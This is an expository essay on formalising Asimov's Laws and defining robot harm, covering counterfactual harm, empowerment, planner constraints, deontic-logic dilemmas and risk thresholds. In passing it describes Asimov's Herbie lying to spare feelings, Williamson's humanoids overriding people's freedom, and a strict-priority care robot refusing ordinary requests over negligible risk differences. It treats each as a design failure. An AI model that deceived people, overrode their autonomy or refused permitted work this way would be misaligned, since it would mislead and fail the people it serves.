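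The most recent work, a 2026 expansion of Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's *Quantifying Harm* (2022), measures harm as the gap between the actual outcome and either the default or the better alternative, whichever is lower. By this measure, treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%, compared with 0% and 10% for Richens and colleagues. Treatment 1 harms the patients who die of the disease but would have survived with treatment 2, which is 80% of the 20% who die. Treatment 2 harms everyone it kills, including those the disease would have killed anyway. Both teams still prefer treatment 1, but they would give a regulator very different estimates of harm.

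The same work also discusses harm to groups. One seemingly natural measure, the sum of everyone's expected harm, treats a policy that is certain to injure one particular person as equal to one that spreads the same total risk over a thousand people. Many people object more strongly to the first. They also object if all the victims come from one poor minority, even when the total harm is no higher.

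Both definitions are hard to use in a moving robot. Beckers and colleagues concede that their calculation is intractable in general, though they expect most practical models to be small enough to compute. Richens and colleagues doubt this, because even their drug model allows a continuous range of doses. Their formula is easier to compute, but it needs a causal model. Such a model is far easier to write for a clinical trial than for a care home at dinner time.

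### Keeping people's options open

Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani avoid the word "harm" altogether. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017), they propose that robots should protect people's *empowerment*, the amount of influence that a person's actions can have over what the person later perceives. In symbols:

empowerment = max I(A; S)

A is what the person does and S is what they sense afterwards. I is the mutual information between them, which measures in bits how much one can learn about A from S. The "max" means that we assume the pattern of actions that makes I largest. If a resident can walk to four distinguishable places, her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If a robot blocks one of the routes, her empowerment falls to about 1.6 bits. It is zero if she is dead or locked in a bare cell where nothing she does makes any difference.

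Salge and Polani use three versions of the measure, each roughly corresponding to a Law. For the First Law, the robot protects the person's empowerment. For the Second, it protects the person's ability to affect what the robot senses, which keeps the robot within reach and responsive. For the Third, it protects its own empowerment, which it would lose if it broke down.

In one simulation, a laser barrier blocks a person's way but can't hurt the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam and lets them past, so a robot following the measure would go there, but only when the person was near enough to the barrier to benefit. It would also avoid standing right beside the person, where it would be in the way. The robot would do both without programmed rules about lasers or crowding people.

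In a related experiment, a computer-controlled companion in a dungeon game was programmed to preserve both its own empowerment and the player's. It first saved itself and then killed two enemies who threatened the player. But it kept out of the player's line of fire, because it assumed the player might shoot it at any moment. The researchers had to add an assumption of trust before it would stay close. When a real robot followed a person around a room, the empowerment measure kept it away from walls and out of a narrow gap where it could have got stuck.

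These are small demonstrations, and Salge and Polani propose empowerment as a background guide for a robot doing its main job, not as a complete ethics. Empowerment is attractive mainly because it counts lost freedom as a loss. Williamson's humanoids, which take away knives, car keys and novels for people's own good, would score badly on it.

Empowerment's main weakness is that it counts a person's options regardless of their value. Ten doors to broom cupboards count as much as ten doors to gardens. A crowbar increases a burglar's empowerment, so a robot serving him might fetch it. Pain doesn't count either unless it stops someone from doing something, so a robot could pinch a resident every morning without reducing her empowerment.

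### Lies and disappointed hopes

In Asimov's "Liar!" (1941), a manufacturing accident produces Herbie, a robot that can read minds. Herbie knows that Susan Calvin is in love with a colleague, and tells her that the colleague loves her too. He tells a mathematician that the director has resigned and named him as successor. Both statements are lies, which Herbie tells because he takes the First Law to forbid hurting people's feelings. When Calvin discovers that her colleague is about to marry someone else, she takes revenge. The director and the mathematician want Herbie to explain what went wrong in his manufacture. Hearing the answer from a machine would humiliate them, but not hearing it would frustrate them. Calvin repeats this dilemma to Herbie until his mind collapses.

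Force limits don't cover what Herbie does, because he never touches anyone. A designer who adopts them as the definition of harm has decided that hurt feelings don't count. That definition would have saved Herbie's sanity, but it would also permit a robot to bully a resident until she cried.

Counterfactual harm does better if the robot looks far enough ahead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that hearing the truth leaves Calvin's well-being at 4, while the lie raises it to 8 tonight and drops it to 1 next month, when she finds out. With the truth as the default, the harm of the lie is zero if the robot considers only tonight, which was Herbie's mistake, and 3 if it considers next month. The formula would also have prevented his breakdown, because a robot can compare two harms and choose the smaller, or pick either if they are equal.

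The same calculation separates white lies from serious ones fairly well. If a robot tells a resident that her singing is lovely, and she never learns otherwise, the harm is probably zero. If it tells her that a worrying scan was clear, she misses her treatment and the harm is large. But some people would rather not be deceived even when the lie has no consequences. Richens's formula can include this preference because it allows a person's utility to depend on what the robot does as well as on the result. The designer must then decide how much a lie lowers a person's utility, and different residents would give different answers.

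Empowerment barely captures the harm of the lie, because Calvin can do the same things after it as before, and the measure doesn't depend on what she believes about them. It does detect one kind of emotional harm, the misery of finding that nothing you do has any effect. Salge and Polani cite psychological work that links this condition to mental illness. Heartbreak would count only if it reduced Calvin's control over her surroundings.

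### Surgery

Any definition of harm has to allow surgeons to cut people open for their own good, but pressure limits would forbid it. A scalpel pressing with one newton on a tenth of a square millimetre exerts 1,000 newtons per square centimetre, about seven times ISO's limit for the abdomen. The limits are meant to prevent pain, but defining harm as pain would be worse, because a robot could then cut an anaesthetised patient without limit. Standards bodies handle this by restricting where their rules apply. The standard for measuring contact forces, as summarised in iTeh Standards' *Robotics*, excludes medical robots, though its methods may sometimes suit them.

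Under a counterfactual definition, whether an action counts as harm depends on which effects the designer includes. Compared with leaving a burst appendix untreated, an operation that saves the patient does no harm overall, but the incision by itself does. Richens and colleagues accept both conclusions, as answers to different questions. They compare two cases with the same causal structure. In one, a thief takes a dollar from Bob, which prevents a second thief from taking two. In the other, someone shoots Bob painlessly because a torturer is about to kill him slowly. People tend to say that the thief harmed Bob and the shooter didn't, so Richens and colleagues count only the direct effect in the first case and the total effect in the second. The total effect seems right for surgery, but they offer no general rule that a robot could use to choose between the two.

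Consent is another difficulty. If the patient's utility depends only on survival, a robot that operates on her against her will and saves her life has done no harm. The Finnish participants who disliked robot nurses that forced medication on patients would probably disagree. The designer can again add a penalty for overriding a refusal, but has to decide how large it should be. If the penalty is finite, a large enough medical benefit will outweigh it.

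An empowerment-driven robot would probably never begin the operation. Salge and Polani's simplest method picks the action that leads to the best next state, and here the next state is an unconscious patient with no control over anything. A robot that planned months ahead could see that the patient would walk again, but predicting that far is much harder. Planning ahead also might not help the robot recognize harm that leaves people's abilities intact. When Williamson's humanoids operate on people's brains to remove the urge to rebel, the patients can still move, speak and open doors as before. Empowerment measures what people could do, whether or not they would ever want to, so the surgery might not lower it.

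A designer can combine these definitions. A care robot could observe force limits in its ordinary movements, compare plans by their counterfactual harm, and use empowerment to choose between plans that are otherwise about equal. Someone would still have to write the exception to the force limits for catching a falling resident, choose the defaults, and decide how much harm a lie counts as. A more modest approach, which Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni took in 1994, is to leave "harm" undefined and list the particular conditions a machine must not bring about.

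## Writing the Laws in formal logic

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) begins with two machines that do exactly what people ask. A construction robot fills a pothole, then leaves its steamroller, some lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. A software agent gets disk usage below 90% by deleting irreplaceable documents. Neither order ruled out the damage, presumably because it didn't occur to anyone to do so.

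Both machines are *planners*. A planner starts with a description of the world, a goal, and a list of actions, each with the conditions it needs and the changes it makes. It searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Weld and Etzioni considered giving the planner a utility function, but then it would have to look for the best plan instead of any acceptable one, and in the worst case it would have to examine every plan. They also considered making it prove that each action was harmless, but that would take far too long in a logic general enough for the job. So they let the designer describe harm in only two kinds of statement, *dont-disturb* and *restore*.

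### Conditions the robot must not disturb

A dont-disturb constraint names a condition, C. If C is true when the robot receives its command, C must still be true after every action in the plan. With W₀ for the world at the start and W₁ to Wₙ for the world after each of n actions:

dont-disturb(C): if C holds in W₀, then C holds in W₁, W₂, …, Wₙ

A restore constraint applies only to the end of the plan, and it makes an exception for goals that rule the condition out:

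restore(C): if C holds in W₀, then C holds in Wₙ, or the goal implies that C is false

A care home might give its robot a dont-disturb constraint that the medicine cabinet stays locked and a restore constraint that the kitchen door is shut. The robot can open the kitchen door to carry soup through, provided it shuts the door afterwards. It obeys an order to leave the door open but refuses an order to unlock the cabinet, because dont-disturb constraints outrank the goal and the goal outranks restore constraints.

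The top half of this ranking follows Asimov in putting safety above orders. Restore has no equivalent in the Laws, but the pothole robot needs it. A dont-disturb constraint that kept the highway clear would prevent the robot from parking its steamroller there even temporarily, so it could never fill the hole.

Both constraints forbid only new damage. Suppose a designer wants all of someone's files to be private, and one is already public when the robot starts work. The robot must not expose any others, but it need not make that one private. As a result, dont-disturb constraints can't contradict one another, because a robot that does nothing satisfies them all. With ordinary rules about behaviour, no program can check for contradictions in every case.

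### Deleting a file

In Weld and Etzioni's main example, someone orders the software agent to free some disk space. Slightly simplified, its constraint is:

dont-disturb(f is on the backup tape, or f is on the disk)

The letter f stands for any file. The agent considers deleting a file called paper.tex. Before it adds an action to the plan, it compares each of the action's effects with each constraint, and here it works out that the deletion breaks the constraint if paper.tex isn't on the tape. It has no backup, so the planner has four possible responses:

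- **Disavow.** If the effect was already true at the start, the action makes nothing worse and the planner can go ahead. This fails here, because paper.tex still exists.
- **Confront.** Some actions do damage only under a certain condition, and the planner can make sure that the condition is false when it acts. A trolley might spill soup only if the bowls are uncovered, so a robot could cover them first. This fails too, because deleting a file removes it under any condition.
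- **Evade.** The constraint allows a file to leave the disk if it is on the tape, so the planner can add a step that copies paper.tex to the tape.
- **Refuse.** The planner drops the deletion and looks for another way to free some space. If it can't find a safe one, it disobeys the order.

The agent therefore either backs up the file or leaves it alone. Each comparison is quick, but the constraints may rule out all the easy plans, and the planner would then have to search much longer and might never finish.

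For restore constraints, the planner first finds a safe plan, ignoring mess, then adds steps to clean up. Those steps can make new messes. If wiping a counter drops crumbs on a clean floor, the planner has to sweep the floor or catch the crumbs. When it can't clean something up, it skips that item and continues. It can also miss a plan that leaves no mess, because it may already have chosen a method that leaves a permanent one. Weld and Etzioni hadn't encountered this problem in the cases they investigated. They thought this was because most actions in software and kitchens are easy to reverse.

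### What the planner leaves out

Weld and Etzioni assume that the planner has complete and correct information about the starting state, that each action has exactly the effects its description lists, and that only the robot changes the world. These were standard assumptions in planning research, but the last one leaves the First Law's inaction clause with nothing to apply to, because nobody will choke or fall downstairs while the robot stands still.

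They leave the clause among their open questions and call it *vigilance*, which means that an agent prevents a person from harming herself. The message "Do you *really* want to delete all your files?" is a primitive form of it. They suggest that a designer could add a name to each constraint. With "self", the constraint would restrict only the agent. With "Sam", the agent would also try to stop Sam from breaking the constraint and would clean up after him. With "everyone", it would do both for the whole world.

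They explain why this would probably go badly. The agent doesn't know what Sam is trying to do, so it might tidy away things he is still using. They guess that users would find vigilance "extremely annoying". And since a real agent never has complete information, it might turn down useful work and spend all its time checking for dangers it could prevent, like a soup robot that has to look behind all twenty doors.

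They also leave open how much a robot may use up in reaching its goal (how many eggs it may break to make an omelette, for example), how it should trade one harm off against another without a utility function, and whether constraints like these are the right way to represent harm at all. The last doubt is justified, because the robot avoids only the harms that somebody remembered to list. A designer who protects documents but forgets photographs will get an agent that deletes photographs. Still, for a machine with a narrow job, an engineer can write a list of this kind and a program can check it.

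Later researchers replaced the list of protected conditions with a general test of what a plan causes. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) defines a do-no-harm principle that permits a plan if it causes none of the bad facts that hold at the end. Doing nothing is always permissible under this principle, because it causes nothing. Lindner, Mattmueller and Nebel (2019) describe the First Law as a stricter version, because it also forbids inaction when the robot could have avoided the harm. The 2022 definition is looser than dont-disturb in one way. It considers only the final state, so it would allow a robot to dangle a resident out of a window if it pulled her back in unharmed.

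### Acting only with a proof

To state a duty to rescue people, a designer needs a language for what a robot ought to do as well as what it must not do. The logic of necessity is unsuitable because a rule for robots has to allow for the possibility that a robot breaks it. Shea-Blymyer (2021), in *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems*, gives the example of the rule that a car should stop at a stop sign. As a statement of necessity, this becomes "in every possible future, the car stops", which excludes the possibility that the car drives through.

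The Finnish philosopher Georg von Wright developed deontic logic for this purpose in 1951. It adds a symbol for obligation to ordinary logic and defines two others from it:

- O(p): p ought to be the case.
- P(p): p is permissible, which means that not-p isn't obligatory.
- F(p): p is forbidden, which means that not-p is obligatory.

In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) proposed that robots should perform only actions "that can be proved ethically permissible in a human-selected deontic logic". People first choose an ethical code in English. Engineers then translate it into the logic and add general facts about time and events, and local facts such as a hospital's floor plan. Before the robot does anything significant, a program called a theorem prover has to prove that the code permits the action. If the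 prover can't determine whether the action is permitted, the robot suspends what it is doing and human overseers decide.

They prefer proof to testing because a robot can pass every test and still fail the next one. They also want the proofs to come with plain English explanations, so that overseers can see why the robot did what it did.

Their example has two robots working overnight in an intensive care unit. One could switch off a patient's life support so that five other people can have her organs. The other could delay an expensive painkiller to save the hospital money. Four ethical codes are available:

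- One requires the first robot to switch off the life support.
- One requires the second robot to give the painkiller on time.
- One requires the first robot to switch off the life support and the second to delay the painkiller.
- One requires the robots to keep the life support on and give the painkiller on time.

For each code, the prover checks whether both patients are certain to get proper care if the robots meet their obligations. Only the last code guarantees this.

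That is unsurprising because the last code names both actions and requires the right choice each time. Its writers made all the moral judgements, and the prover only confirmed what followed from them. Bringsjord and colleagues accept this division of labour and express no preference between ethical theories. They also advise against building robots for life-or-death work if nobody can state the governing principles in clear English.

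Speed was also a concern because proofs tend to take longer in more expressive logics. Bringsjord and colleagues guessed that a robot's rules and facts would total no more than four million formulas, which they thought existing provers could handle. In *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*, Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015) translated standard deontic logic into a form that Hyper, an existing general-purpose prover, could use, which showed that a special prover was not needed.

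### The three Laws in symbols

Standard deontic logic covers what ought to be the case, but not who ought to bring it about. Bringsjord and colleagues therefore used a logic from the philosopher John Horty that can express "the robot sees to it that p". If we write this as [r]p, the Laws look roughly like this:

| Law | In symbols |
|---|---|
| First, the ban | If p injures a human: O(not [r]p) |
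| First, the inaction clause | If p injures a human: O([r] not-p) |
| Second | If a human orders p, and [r]p doesn't break the First Law: O([r]p) |
| Third | If staying intact doesn't break the First or Second Law: O([r] intact) |

The two halves of the First Law differ only in where the "not" goes. The ban means the robot must not bring about the injury, while the inaction clause means it must make sure the injury does not happen, whoever or whatever would have caused it.

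Bringsjord and colleagues didn't formalise all three Laws, because that would take a more expressive logic than the one they were presenting. In a footnote, they give the sort of formula that the First Law would need: for every robot, every human and every state of affairs that injures the human, the robot ought to see to it that the state of affairs doesn't come about. This has the form of the inaction clause, with no condition about what the robot is able to do. Read literally, it gives a robot a duty to prevent an accident on another continent, even if the robot has no way of doing so.

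The symbols don't define "injures" or "orders" either. A designer still has to choose one of the definitions of harm and connect it to the robot's sensors.

The inaction clause also fits badly with the rule that a robot must prove an action is permitted before taking it. Doing nothing can violate the clause, so the robot needs a proof for that too. If it can't find a proof for any option, it has no permitted option. It can call the overseers, as Bringsjord and colleagues recommend, but a choking resident may die before they answer.

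### Two people in danger and one robot

Suppose that two residents, Ada and Ben, are choking at opposite ends of a corridor. The robot can reach either of them in time but not both. Let *a* stand for "the robot saves Ada" and *b* for "the robot saves Ben". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* sets out a proof that applies directly to this case:

1. By the inaction clause, O(a).
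2. By the same clause, O(b).
3. The robot can't do both, so if it saves Ben, it doesn't save Ada: b implies not-a.
4. If an action is obligatory, so is whatever it unavoidably involves. From steps 2 and 3, O(not-a).
5. Nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden. From step 1, it is false that O(not-a).

Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other. In ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so the robot can now prove that it ought to save Ada, that it ought to go back to the kitchen, and that it may hit a visitor. Bringsjord and colleagues proposed, as a safeguard, that a robot must prove an action is permitted before taking it. The safeguard fails here because the robot can prove that every action is permitted.

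Conflicting orders can have the same effect. If one resident tells the robot to open a window and another tells it to keep the window shut, the Second Law produces a contradiction almost immediately.

Asimov's ranking can't prevent this, because it settles conflicts only between different Laws, and here both duties come from the same one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this objection to ranked moral rules in general. It also reports a defence by the philosopher Ruth Marcus, who suggested that rules are consistent if there is some possible world where people can always obey all of them. The Laws pass that test, because there could be a world where nobody is ever in danger and nobody ever gives conflicting orders, but the robot in the corridor still can't fulfil both its duties.

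In *Verification of Logical Consistency in Robotic Reasoning*, Qu and Veres (2018) point out that a blackmailer who threatens suicide, like the one in Clarke's example, could create a contradiction on purpose. They suggest a further law that a robot should not let itself "be dictated by communicated conditions which make its logic contradictory". This would deal with the blackmailer, but it is too broad. If Ada and Ben both call for help over the intercom, their calls also make the robot's logic contradictory, and the robot should not ignore them for that reason.

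Qu and Veres focus mainly on detecting contradictions quickly enough for a robot to use the result. Before a robot acts, their method checks its rules against what it believes and what it expects to happen. If the robot is unsure whether a shape is a person, it checks both possibilities, and when safety is at stake it may take only actions that break no rule in either case. The method also produces an example of how the contradiction arises, which helps programmers fix it. It doesn't resolve the contradiction itself, but Qu and Veres suggest that the robot might gather more data or try another plan. More data would help if the robot had mistaken a coat on a chair for Ben, but not if both residents really were choking.

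### When someone has already broken a rule

Standard deontic logic also has trouble with duties that arise because someone has failed in another duty. Bringsjord and colleagues see this as a threat to their own programme, because robots will work alongside people, and people don't always do what they should. They use a paradox that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963:

- Jones ought to perform a life-saving operation.
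- It ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient that he is going to.
- If he doesn't perform it, he ought not to tell her that he will.
- He doesn't perform it.

This situation is ordinary and has probably happened in some hospital. But in standard deontic logic, the first two statements imply that Jones ought to tell the patient, and the last two imply that he ought not to. This is another contradiction, from which any statement can be derived.

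A care robot would need many duties of this kind. It should not knock a resident over, but if it does, it should call a nurse and stay with the resident. The Laws contain nothing so specific, and the inaction clause applies only if leaving the resident on the floor would do further harm.

Some newer logics handle such cases with *conditional obligations*, which are based on what would be best given that the failure has happened. Shea-Blymyer tests one such logic on the rules that a holiday cottage must have no fence, and that if it has one, the fence must be white. The logic gives the right answer as long as the owner could have avoided having a fence. If the fence was unavoidable, the contradiction comes back, although a person would just paint the fence white.

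### Repairs and what they cost

Logicians have long known about these problems. *Deontic Logic*, a survey chapter, calls the name "standard deontic logic" a misnomer because nobody treats the system as a standard any more. It also considers the earliest systems unsuitable for reasoning about norms because they ruled out conflicts between norms. The table shows how the main repairs would apply to Ada and Ben.

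| Repair | What happens in the corridor | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the two duties with one: O(a or b) | The robot does right whichever resident it saves. | The designer has to rewrite the inaction clause, and decide what the robot should do if one rescue would save more people than the other. |
| Give up the principle behind step 4 or step 5 | Both duties remain, without a contradiction. | The robot loses inferences it needs elsewhere. Without step 4, a duty to bring Ada her soup no longer implies a duty to leave the kitchen. |
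| Use a *paraconsistent* logic, where a contradiction doesn't imply everything | The robot can no longer prove that it may hit a visitor. | The logic gives up some widely accepted principles, and the robot still doesn't know whom to save. |
| Make the rules *defeasible*, so that a stronger rule can defeat a weaker one | The stronger duty wins, if there is one. | Somebody has to decide which rules are stronger, and the repair doesn't help if the duties are equal. |

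For this case, the single duty to save one or the other seems the best choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that when a rescuer can reach only one of two drowning people, few would say she does wrong whichever she saves. But the new duty differs from Asimov's because it requires a robot to do the best it can, rather than to let no human being come to harm.

Defeasible rules suit the Laws better as a whole. A defeasible rule has the form "if this, then normally that", and its conclusion stands unless a stronger applicable rule leads to the opposite conclusion. A *strict* rule has no exceptions. The Second and Third Laws are already defeasible, so a designer can replace their "unless" clauses with a statement that the First Law is stronger than the Second and the Second is stronger than the Third. If somebody orders the robot to hit Ben, the First Law defeats the duty that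 the order creates, so no contradiction arises.

However, the duties to Ada and Ben are two applications of one rule, so neither is stronger. A cautious defeasible logic draws neither conclusion, which avoids the contradiction but leaves the robot with no duty to save anyone. The designer could add tie-breaking rules, such as saving the nearer person or saving the child, but each new rule needs a place in the ranking and can conflict with the others.

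Shea-Blymyer also relays the objection that when rules can be overridden, it can be impossible to tell whether a robot broke a rule or was allowed to ignore it. Ben's family would want to know whether the robot had failed him or had made a choice that its rules allowed. A log of which rule overrode which would answer part of their question, but only if the rules had been ranked sensibly.

Most systems deal with one type of conflict at a time. *Reasoning With and About Normative Conflicts* (van Berkel and Straßer, 2025) combines three: duties that arise from an earlier failure, specific rules that override general ones, and true dilemmas. A care robot might well face all three in one evening. In the paper's calculus, each norm supports arguments that can attack other arguments, so a program can reason about conflicts between norms.

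### Recent encodings

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) encodes a rule for a care robot in which the exception has its own exception. When a user asks the robot to open the curtains, it should do so unless the user is undressed. If the user is undressed but highly distressed, it should still open them. The rule takes four lines of *answer set programming*, a language in which "not" before a statement means that the statement can't be derived from the program. The program can also produce explanations, such as that the robot can't open the curtains while the user is undressed.

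This meaning of "not" lets a robot act without complete information, but the designer has to choose the robot's default assumptions carefully. If the robot doesn't know whether the user is dressed, it assumes she is undressed and keeps the curtains closed to protect her privacy. If it doesn't know whether she is distressed, it assumes she is calm. The robot would therefore keep the curtains closed if an undressed user were panicking quietly.

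The most complete recent test of defeasible rules on a robot is *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026). It doesn't use Asimov's Laws, but it shows what happens when rules of this type have to control a moving machine. In the test, a simulated robot arm pushes a cube across a grid of nine squares. The rules forbid the middle square unless a green sign permits it. If the cube enters that square illegally, a backup duty requires the robot to move it to the nearest legal one. Duties of this sort cause a contradiction in standard deontic logic.

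The robot saw the grid through a camera and used a learned model to predict where each push would send the cube. One version discarded every push it expected to break the law. It kept the cube entirely out of forbidden squares in 64.7% of 400 runs, 5.9 times as often as a version that ignored the law. When Waldner and colleagues added a safety margin to allow for errors in perception, the figure rose to 88.7%.

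Some of the remaining violations came from false premises. The robot would predict that the cube would stop in a legal square and validly infer that the push was allowed, but the cube would slide into the middle square. The rule "not in the middle square" was also ambiguous. It could apply to the cube's centre or to the whole cube, and the robot could check the cube's position after each push or all along its path. These readings are all faithful to the rule, but they produced very different rates of compliance. "Do not injure a human being" will leave much more room for interpretation than this rule about one square on a grid.

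Waldner and colleagues also deliberately wrote a conflict into their rules. When the sign turns red, one rule requires the cube to be in the middle square and another forbids it. A third rule detects the conflict and orders the robot to stop moving. Stopping is a sensible response to contradictory instructions for a robot pushing a cube, and for many industrial machines, but in the corridor it would mean that both Ada and Ben die.

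*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes a program that uses Asimov's Laws as a test case, "despite their obvious shortcomings". A simulator predicts the outcome of each of two or three possible tasks, and a separate program called a governor uses the Laws to rank them. Because the governor compares tasks instead of deriving obligations, it can't end up with contradictory duties. If every task harms somebody, one may still be the least bad, and if saving Ada and saving Ben rank equally, the robot can do either. However, the designer has to specify how to rank the tasks, which is harder when the simulator can predict only that a task will probably hurt someone.

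## Ranking the Laws when outcomes are uncertain

A resident in a care home tells the robot to bring her hot soup. If it brings the soup, there is a 0.0010 chance that she scalds herself. If it refuses, there is a 0.0009 chance that she gets up to fetch the soup and falls. These numbers are invented, and for now a scald and a fall count as equally bad. The Second Law requires the robot to obey unless the order conflicts with the First Law, so a designer has to decide whether one extra injury in 10,000 errands amounts to a conflict.

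### Strict priority

The most literal reading of the "unless" clauses is *strict priority*, in which a lower rule counts only when the options tie on every higher one. Decision theorists also call this lexicographic order, because dictionaries sort words the same way, using the second letter only to order words that share the same first letter.

Under strict priority, the robot first looks for the option with the lowest chance of injury. Refusing has the lower chance by 0.0001, so the robot refuses without considering the order. Hardly anyone could check whether it was right, because a researcher would need records of about 1.5 million errands of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting such a small difference. The robot's own estimates will be much rougher, so whether the resident gets her lunch depends mostly on errors in them.

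The resident's order would count if the two risks were exactly equal, but estimates with several decimal places almost never are. The Second Law therefore almost never matters, and the Third matters even less, because it applies only when the options tie under both of the other Laws. A robot like this doesn't really obey people. If the risk of bringing soup came out lower, at 0.0008, the robot would bring it even if the resident had told it not to. Her orders would affect its behaviour only by changing the risks, for instance if she were more likely to get up when annoyed.

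Better estimates of harm don't solve this, because her order would still have no effect on the robot's decision. A broken hip is usually worse for an old woman than a scald. If a fall counts as three times as bad, the expected harm of refusing rises to 0.0027, against 0.0010 for bringing the soup, so the robot brings it, as she wanted.

### Risk thresholds

A designer can give the order some influence by setting a *risk threshold*, a probability of harm below which the robot treats the First Law as satisfied. With a threshold of 0.005, both options count as satisfying the First Law, so the robot follows the order. Waiters follow roughly this rule with their customers.

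However, small risks add up. If each errand carries an independent 0.001 chance of injury, the chance of at least one injury in 1,000 errands is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A robot that takes three meals a day to 30 residents makes 1,000 deliveries in about 11 days. If every errand were right at the threshold, the chance would be over 99%.

The 63% chance of hurting someone is not a decisive objection to the threshold, because refusing 1,000 times is hardly any safer. By the same formula, refusing gives about a 59% chance of at least one fall. The threshold therefore accounts for about four percentage points of the risk, and the rest exists because old people need lunch whether or not the robot helps.

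The designer might instead limit the total risk, say to a 5% chance of injury over 1,000 errands. That is about 0.00005 per errand, and both options exceed that. Alternatively, the designer could allow the robot a total of 0.05 expected injuries. The robot would reach that total after 50 deliveries, on its first day, and would then have to refuse the next order even though refusing is dangerous too. A limit on total risk makes more sense if it covers only the risk the robot adds compared with some default, but the designer then has to choose the default, as with counterfactual harm.

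Thresholds have two other weaknesses. A robot that relies on one ignores differences between the risks below it, so if someone tells the robot to hurry, and hurrying raises the risk from 0.0005 to 0.004, it hurries. The robot also has no way to choose when every option is too dangerous. If a resident's room is on fire, carrying her out might have a 10% chance of injuring her and leaving her there a 90% chance, and both are above the threshold.

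Some researchers in machine learning compare each option with the safest one available. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which is about training neural networks to put care first, describes a method of this kind by Wray and colleagues. Their method lets a machine pursue a lower goal as long as what it gives up of the higher ones stays within a set allowance. The table applies an allowance of 0.0005 to three orders.

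| Order | Risk if the robot obeys | Risk if it doesn't | Strict priority | Threshold of 0.005 | Allowance of 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring the soup | 0.0010 | 0.0009 | Refuses | Obeys | Obeys |
| Hurry | 0.004 | 0.0005 | Refuses | Obeys | Refuses |
| Leave her in the burning room | 0.9 | 0.1 | Refuses | No answer | Refuses |

Most people would probably agree with the last column. An allowance can still let risk build up if the robot compares each order with whatever it is already doing. Ten requests to make the soup a little hotter or the bowl a little fuller, each adding 0.0004, would take the risk from 0.001 to 0.005, though no single request exceeds the allowance. Comparing every option with the safest one prevents this, but then the robot's choice depends on which other options are available. If the kitchen starts to offer lukewarm soup in a lidded cup, with a risk of 0.0003,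 the robot will stop bringing hot soup to anyone.

### Weights

Expected utility replaces the ranking with an exchange rate. Suppose that obeying an order is worth 1 point and an injury costs W points. The robot brings the soup if:

1 > W × 0.0001

This holds when W is less than 10,000. A designer who sets W at 5,000 gets the same three answers as in the table's last column. The robot brings the soup, doesn't hurry (the extra risk would subtract 17.5 points), and carries the resident out of the fire.

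A problem arises when many small benefits depend on one large harm. A program that directs all the robots in a chain of care homes might be able to complete 6,000 deliveries on time only by letting a trolley hit a man standing in a corridor. The deliveries add 6,000 points and the injury subtracts 5,000, so the program lets the trolley hit him. Raising W to 20,000 would protect the man, but the first resident would no longer get her soup, and 20,001 deliveries would still outweigh his injury. No finite value of W both lets the robot take the risk with the soup and protects the man however many deliveries are at stake.

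Strict priority protects him, but it conflicts with *continuity*, a standard axiom of expected utility. The axiom implies that if one outcome is better than another, adding a small enough chance of disaster to the better one doesn't reverse the preference. People who cross the road to buy a newspaper seem to accept this, even if they would say that no number of newspapers is worth a life.

Capping the benefits helps. If an injury counts for -5,000 points and orders can never add up to more than 1,000, no number of orders will outweigh an injury that is sure to happen. They can still outweigh a 19% chance of one, which counts for only -950. A designer could deal with that by forbidding any plan that adds more than, say, 1% to someone's risk of injury, and using weights to choose among the remaining plans.

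### The robot that ran in circles

Asimov (1942), in *Runaround*, described a robot that weighs the Laws against each other. Two engineers on Mercury send the robot, Speedy, to a pool of selenium. They need the selenium to repair the equipment that protects them from the sun, but the pool gives off carbon monoxide, which corrodes robots. Speedy's makers have strengthened its Third Law because it is as expensive "as a battleship", and the engineer who sent it gave the order casually.

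Asimov gives no equation for the balance that keeps Speedy circling, but a simple one reproduces it. Say that the order pulls Speedy towards the pool with a strength of 2, and the danger pushes it away with a strength of 50/r², where r is its distance from the pool. The two are equal when:

50/r² = 2, so r = 5

At a distance of 10 the push is only 0.5, so Speedy moves in, but at 2 it is 12.5, so Speedy backs away. Either way it ends up at 5, where nothing stops it from moving sideways, and it runs round the pool.

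The engineers try to drive Speedy out of the circle by throwing jars of oxalic acid, which releases more carbon monoxide in the heat. If that raises the 50 to 72, the balance point moves out to 6, then returns to 5 when the gas drifts away. A more urgent order wouldn't necessarily work either, because one with a strength of 8 would bring Speedy in to 2.5, where it would circle again. One of the engineers realises that "we can only change the position of balance".

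The Laws as written don't allow this, because the Third Law yields to the Second however weak the order is. Under strict priority, Speedy would go straight to the pool. That would get the selenium, but at the risk of losing a very expensive robot over an order nobody had marked as important.

Speedy circles partly because of the weights, but also because it responds only to the forces at the spot where it is standing. A robot that compared the expected utility of whole trips would either fetch the selenium or go home. Speedy gets no selenium and spends hours in corrosive gas, until it is limping. Some real machines work similarly. *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* (Gerdes and Thornton, 2016) lists driving systems that treat hazards as electric fields, or surround the car with "virtual bumpers". Roboticists have long known that a machine steered by such forces can get stuck where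 they cancel out.

In the end one engineer, Powell, walks out into the sun, where he will die unless Speedy rescues him. Even the First Law takes a while to work. Speedy steps forward, stops, and recites some Gilbert and Sullivan before carrying Powell into the shade. The engineers then send it to a different pool with orders to get the selenium no matter what, and it returns in 42 minutes.

The inaction clause would have sent Speedy into the pool on the first trip if he had known that the engineers' lives depended on the selenium. But he knew from the original order only that they needed some and where to find it.

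### What the robot knows

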